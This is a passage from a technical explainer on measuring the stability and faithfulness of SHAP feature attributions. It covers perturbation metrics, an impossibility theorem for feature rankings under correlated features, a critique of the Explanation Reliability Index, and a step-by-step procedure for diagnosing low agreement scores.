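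Some supporters of these scores don't claim that agreement is enough. Sakib and colleagues call their score a "proxy signal" for consistent behaviour and report it alongside fidelity. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" and suggest combining it with a test of usefulness.

A perturbed-input test can provide information that tests of accuracy and faithfulness don't. Suppose a credit model is accurate, including on data from another bank where local shortcuts would fail, and tests show that its explanations are faithful. The bank may still want to know whether rounding an applicant's income would change the reasons in the refusal letter, and it can find out by perturbing the input. The test can also pick out cases for a person to inspect, which requires much weaker evidence than declaring the model faulty.

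The faithfulness test has to be separate from the cosine. One common measure, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes, is infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x-I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The formula compares the change in output predicted from the attributions with the actual change. For SHAP, a researcher can replace a set of features with their baseline values and use the sum of those features' SHAP values as the predicted change.

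In the first worked example, the model's output was 19 and the attribution vector was (5, 4). Removing the first feature lowers the output by 7, removing the second lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 9. The vector predicts drops of 5, 4 and 9, so its mean squared error is 2.7. The wrong vector (20, −11) also satisfies the sum rule, but its error is 153. Even exact SHAP values have some error here, because two fixed numbers can't reproduce the interaction between the features.

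Stability and faithfulness can conflict, though they don't have to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as a conflict between faithfulness at one input and average faithfulness over its neighbourhood. Averaging over nearby inputs makes an explanation more stable but less precise about the individual input. Someone who was refused a loan, for example, presumably wants an explanation specific to their own application.

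### When an explanation should change

Calling stability necessary assumes that the model behaves in the same way before and after a small change, which is the assumption that Agarwal and colleagues criticised in 2022. The first of their three metrics, relative input stability, compares the explanations $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ of an input and a nearby copy with the same predicted class:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

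Division inside the norms is coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. The other two metrics change only the denominator. One uses the model's internal representation, and the other uses the model's output before it is converted to a class. For all three metrics, higher values mean less stability.

One study compared seven methods, including SHAP and random attributions, on three datasets, with 100 test inputs and 50 perturbed copies of each input. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best when the change in explanation was divided by the change in representation or output, as expected, since it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

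A small example shows why the denominator matters. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ if $x_3$ is below 5 and $x_2$ otherwise, with a baseline of zeros. The inputs (1, 1, 4.9) and (1, 1, 5.1) both give an output of 1, but their exact attribution vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The explanation should change because the model outputs $x_1$ for the first input and $x_2$ for the second.

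Dividing by the tiny change in input makes this correct explanation look very unstable. Dividing by the change in output is worse, because the output didn't change at all. The switch may show up in the internal representation, but only if the researcher has access to it and chooses the right layer.

The numerator is also awkward for SHAP because relative change is undefined for a feature whose value starts at zero, like $x_2$ here. A change from 0.001 to 0.003 also counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.3. Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, since changes in small values barely affect it.

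### Stability as an unchanged prediction

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for something else. They turn an explanation into a list of selected features, $\alpha$, and hide everything else. They then add up to $r$ more features at random and check whether the prediction stays the same. The stability rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\left[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\right]$$

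where $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every list that adds at most $r$ features to $\alpha$, $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with only the selected features visible, and $\cong$ means that the predictions match. In one of their images, the features selected by LIME were enough for the model to recognise a sea turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to a coral reef. In another, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same parts of the image, yet their stability rates for two added features were very different.

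This can happen because one feature may prevent many others from changing the prediction. Suppose a model approves a loan if income and employment are visible and either collateral is visible or all three debts are hidden. The explanations {income, employment, collateral} and {income, employment, address} share two of their three features. Adding any one feature to the first never changes the prediction, so its rate is 1. The second has five equally likely cases: adding nothing, adding collateral, or adding one of the three debts. The approval remains only when nothing or collateral is added, so the rate is 0.4.

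Estimating the rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 random lists, however many features there are. The measure suits someone who wants to know whether a short list of features is enough to determine the prediction. But it ignores the signs and sizes of SHAP values, and a list of every feature gets a rate of 1 because no features are left to add.

### Correlated features and the impossibility theorem

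In the earlier retraining example, two models with nearly identical predictions relied on different copies of a feature, and their attribution vectors had a cosine of 0. Models can also split the weight between the copies. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and a model outputs $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$, every value of $w$ gives the same predictions. With the same input and baseline as before, the attribution vector is $(w, 1-w)$. The vectors for a model with $w = 0.8$ and a model with $w = 0.2$ therefore have a cosine of 0.47.

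Nearly identical features cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If two standardised features have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights in a linear regression is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.98, this variance is 50 times as large as it is for uncorrelated features.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as their mean absolute SHAP values. They define three properties:

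- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features. (This is unrelated to SHAP's sum rule, which is also sometimes called completeness.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say income above debt, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model relies more on debt, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

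A feature ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. Ranking each model's features separately loses stability, while using one fixed order for every model loses faithfulness. If two features are interchangeable, the fixed order is wrong for half the models. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness by averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied.

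The proofs were checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but this can't show that the assumption holds for a given dataset. The abstract says that the impossibility applies whenever features are collinear, which is too broad because the features also need to be similarly important. In the paper's Lending Club data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their importance ranking never flipped.

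The theorem doesn't imply a low cosine either, since nearly tied features can swap ranks while the vectors hardly move. The cosine falls further when one feature is much more important than the other in each model. For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive an importance ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. If two models have this ratio but differ in which feature is more important, the cosine over the two features is 0.37. In their experiments with trees six levels deep, the dominant feature appeared in only 1.9 times as many splits as the other. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the cosine is 0.82.

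Their survey trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least three of the 20 models reversed the order of the same pair of correlated features. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Reversals are therefore common, but a dataset counts even if only one pair flips and neither feature matters much, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could flip. The paper calls 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss unstable pairs, but it gives the survey's statistical power as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

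In a study of 50 models on breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons. Some of the instability came from giving each model a different test set. With a fixed test set and fixed training data, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues compared the effect of retraining with that of noise from the explainer. Across 20 neural networks, 380 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and redrew Kernel SHAP's 50 background rows 20 times, 47 pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, 18 were. Retraining was clearly the larger cause of instability in this experiment.

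Averaging over models lowers the flip rate, but it can take many models. For the two tumour measurements, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 30% with an average over 25 and 0% with an average over 50. The 0% may be an artefact, because the study had only 50 models and so only one possible average of 50 different ones. This pair needs about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%, according to the study's own formula.

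The average also describes the training procedure rather than the model that made a particular decision. In a simulation with 25 credit models, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have depended on which model was used. An averaged explanation would give them a stable reason, but it might not be the one the bank's deployed model used. In the two-copy example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which is wrong for both models.

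### The Explanation Reliability Index

The index by Sengupta and colleagues puts several kinds of instability on one scale. For a family of small changes $\tau$ and a measure of difference $d$, it first computes the average drift in the explanation $E(x)$ and then converts it into a score:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[d\bigl(E(x), E(\tau(x))\bigr)\right], \qquad \text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

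Separate versions of the score measure stability under input noise, redundant features, model updates and data shifts, and across successive points in time. If $d$ is one minus the cosine, identical directions score 1, right angles score ½ and opposite directions score ⅓. The score therefore adds no information to the average cosine. The separate scores are useful because they show whether explanations change because of noise, retraining or something else.

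The published results are a poor guide to SHAP's reliability. One of the drifts reported for SHAP is −0.29, but an average of non-negative differences cannot be negative. A random explainer also had less drift over time than SHAP on all three datasets in the main table. On electricity data, its drift was 0.006 and SHAP's was 0.875.

The redundancy score can also register a drift when SHAP has credited the same information consistently. Suppose two identical columns each have a SHAP value of 0.5, and a single column replacing them has a value of 1. The score deletes one of the two values and compares the remaining 0.5 with 1. Adding the two values instead would remove the drift. Some of SHAP's apparent weakness with redundant features may therefore come from deleting the duplicate's value.

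### Finding the cause of a low score

Before rerunning anything, the researcher should check that both vectors explain the same output on the same scale. They should then change one thing at a time.

1. Rerun the explainer with new coalitions but the same model, inputs and background rows. If the two runs disagree, sampling error is lowering the score. Increase the evaluation budget until they agree, then recompute the original comparison. Exact methods can skip this step.

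2. Draw new background rows from the same population. If the original score changes noticeably, use more rows. Then try a second plausible baseline. A large change there means that the result depends on the choice of baseline.

3. For text, score the saved vectors again with another alignment rule, such as adding up the tokens in each word or following the record of edits. If the score rises sharply, the original rule was probably pairing unrelated tokens.

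4. If the comparison involves different models, retrain several times on the same data and explain the same inputs with the same background rows. Then add up the SHAP values of columns that the researcher grouped as near-copies beforehand. If the totals agree but the separate values don't, the models use the same information and divide it differently. Retraining can't be the cause of a low score between two explanations of one fixed model.

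5. Test any remaining difference on the model itself. In the better fraud detector, setting the distance to its baseline value should greatly reduce the output for the stolen card and barely affect it for the hijacked account. If the outputs change in this way, the model really does have different reasons for the two alerts, and someone who knows about fraud has to judge whether both are good ones.

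For example, suppose the SHAP vectors from two retrained credit models for the same application have a cosine of 0.35, and repeated SHAP runs on each model have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The noise correction from earlier estimates the cosine without sampling error at about 0.7. With ten times the sampling budget, the cosine between reruns should rise to about 0.91 and the cosine between models to about 0.64. If the cosine between models stays at 0.64 with new background rows but rises to 0.9 after summing the SHAP values for income and debt-to-income ratio, most of the remaining difference is in how the attribution is split between those two columns.
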